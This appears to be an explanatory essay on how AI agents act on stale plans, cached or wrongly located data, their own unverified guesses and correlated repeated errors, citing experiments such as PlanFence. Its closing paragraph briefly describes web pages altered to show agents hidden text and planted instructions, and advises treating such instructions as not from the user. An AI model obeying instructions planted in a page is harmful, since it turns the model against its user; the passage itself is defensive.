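An agent can have the latest facts and still act wrongly by following a plan based on older ones. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which one agent stores a plan to ship an order, and then a cancellation arrives. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement, which is the cancellation, and the latest plan, which is still to ship. It follows the plan and ships the order.

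Each fact x that the plan depends on has three versions that matter here:

- H(x) is the current version at its source.
- C(x) is the version that the acting agent holds.
- F(x) is the version that the plan was based on.

The agent's memory is current if C(x) = H(x), and its plan is current if F(x) = H(x). In the example, the source and the agent both have version 4 of the requirement, but the plan was based on version 3. Reading the requirement again updates C(x) but can't change F(x).

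A program called PlanFence stores each plan with links to the exact versions of the inputs it was based on. Before an important action, it checks the source of each input for the current version and allows the action only if all three versions match. If they don't, the agent can make one new plan. If the versions still don't match, PlanFence blocks the action.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues changed only the evidence given to a checking program. The program caught none of 30 outdated plans that the acting agent had inherited when it had only a log of what the agent had read. It caught all 30 when it also had the versions each plan was based on.

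In a further test, teams of five agents, all using the same Qwen model, attempted 30 tasks in which the requirement changed once after planning. PlanFence completed all 30. A simpler method that only refreshed the agent's memory completed none, but it was easy to beat because the agent received the new requirement only after it had chosen its action.

In a later test, the acting agent received the new requirement before choosing, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. So a second look at the right moment fixed most decisions, even without links between plans and facts. Yet none of these tasks succeeded, because a reviewing agent still had the old requirement and undid the correct action.

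Agents don't always adapt so well to a new requirement. In 30 earlier runs without any checks, 25 agents had both the new requirement and an outdated plan, and 15 of them followed the plan. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the runs, so the result is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

PlanFence's checks delayed each action by 143–237 milliseconds in simulations of a mobile network, whether the facts changed rarely or often. Announcing every change to every agent caused delays of 52–1,196 milliseconds and was the better choice only when facts changed no more than about once per action.

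The method depends on the application to record what each plan was based on, so PlanFence won't notice a change in a fact that nobody listed. Nor does it check whether the plan made sense in the first place. An agent that works alone can get some of the same protection by noting the commit behind a decision, as it did for the six-hour test run:

> Skip the database tests. As of commit 3f2a91c, only the web pages have changed.

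If there are newer commits, the agent knows that it has to reconsider the decision as well as reread the code.

### Old copies and wrong addresses

An agent that opens a web page may receive a copy that its tool saved earlier. Anthropic's tool, for example, caches results, so it may not return the latest version, according to the documentation page *web fetch tool*.

*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a post on the developer blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, describes a case where Claude reported that a Slack feature had a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Claude linked to the correct page, but that page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The writer asked Claude to check again several times, with different models, and got the same wrong answer each time. The tool was most likely reading a cached copy of the page. If so, every check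 read the same copy, and the repeated answers were no stronger evidence than the first. Developers can tell the tool to bypass the cache.

Databases have a similar problem when they keep copies on several servers. A change reaches the main server first and the copies, called replicas, a little later. If a port changes every 100 hours on average and a replica is 30 seconds behind, the chance that it has the wrong port is only about one in 12,000. But agents often check what they have just changed, which a lagging replica won't have yet. Suppose an agent adds $5 to a $40 price, reads $40 from a replica and concludes that the update failed. If it adds $5 again, the price will be $50. After making a change, the agent should read from the main server, or ask for a version at least as new as its own change.

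The agent can also read a current value from the wrong place. Companies usually test software on a separate system, and an agent that mistakes it for the live one may read the test server's port number instead of the live server's. One computer can also have two versions of the same file. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code can create a git worktree, an extra working copy of a repository, and move its session there. The config.yml in that folder may differ from the one the user has open.

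Looking again at the same address won't show the agent that it is looking in the wrong place. If every command prints the server, folder and branch next to the value, the agent can compare them with where it meant to look. This check matters even more before the agent changes anything, because a command meant to clear test data could delete customers' orders if it runs on the real system.

### When the agent finds its own guess

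Suppose an agent guesses that a supplier's service allows 100 requests a minute, and writes this in both its notes and the project's README file. A month later, the agent may no longer know that it wrote both, so the README could seem to confirm the note.

Suppose the note has a 77% chance of being right, and the README agrees with it. If the README was written independently, the chance rises to 98%, assuming an independent document would agree with a correct note 95% of the time and with a wrong one 5% of the time. If the README is only a copy of the note, the chance stays at 77%. If the agent thinks both cases are equally likely, the chance is 86%.

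Tests that an agent writes for its own code can have the same weakness. An agent that misunderstands how a shop rounds its prices will probably put the mistake in both the code and the test, so the test will pass.

The git history can show which commit last changed a line. If the agent commits under its own name instead of its user's, it can recognise text that it added. But this isn't conclusive, because a colleague who reformats the README becomes the last person to have changed the line. It's safer for the agent to label a guess as "assumed, not checked" wherever it writes one. Chen and colleagues also describe MemTX, a memory system that records which entries were based on others, so that when one turns out to be invalid, the system can invalidate those based on it. To check the request limit itself, the agent should go to the supplier's documentation, which it can't have written.

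### Making the same mistake twice

Suppose an agent misreads 5% of the numbers in screenshots. If it reads a number twice and the errors are independent, both readings will be wrong 0.25% of the time. But a digit that was blurred the first time is still blurred the second time. If e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each reading has an error rate of e = 0.05 and the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both readings are wrong about 3.1% of the time, more than twelve times as often as with independent errors. At a correlation of 1, both are wrong 5% of the time, so the second reading is no help.

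The 0.6 is only an illustration, but *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found higher values when models read images. Six models were asked to follow a spiral and list the eight coloured dots along it in order. Each model saw the same 300 images in three separate runs. Cohen's kappa, which here measures how far two runs agreed on which images they got right, averaged between 0.64 and 0.96, depending on the model. Kappa equals ρ when both runs have the same error rate.

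Some of these images were very hard, and even the best model failed on about a fifth of them, so the correlation may differ for a number in an ordinary screenshot.

Two wrong readings are less dangerous if they differ, because the agent can tell that at least one is wrong. When two runs both failed in this study, they gave the same wrong answer 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. If these rates held for the screenshots, both readings would give the same wrong number in 1.3% to 2.3% of cases. Doubling the images' width and height only raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the hardest images from 20.3% to 22.0%.

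Many readings may be little better than two. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that they couldn't look up. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. With that correlation, N answers are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so 30 answers are worth about 1.1. In practice, combining 30 answers typically reduced the error by just 1.7%. Letting the models debate brought their answers closer together, but left nearly all of the shared error in place.

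Asking a different model helps more, but different models also share mistakes. In the same study, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem. All three studies tested what models know or can estimate, but models reading the same clear text might share fewer mistakes.

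A different method is probably a better check than another opinion. The agent can use a search command to print the line from the file, then try to connect to that port, instead of rereading the port from the screenshot. This avoids misreading a blurred digit, though the agent could still search the wrong file.

Even a different method may not help if somebody has altered a web page to deceive automated readers. Such a page can show agents different text from what people see, or contain instructions meant to influence what the agents do, and it may mislead every model that opens it. The agent should check important claims against a source that the page's owner doesn't control, and it shouldn't treat instructions on the page as coming from its user.
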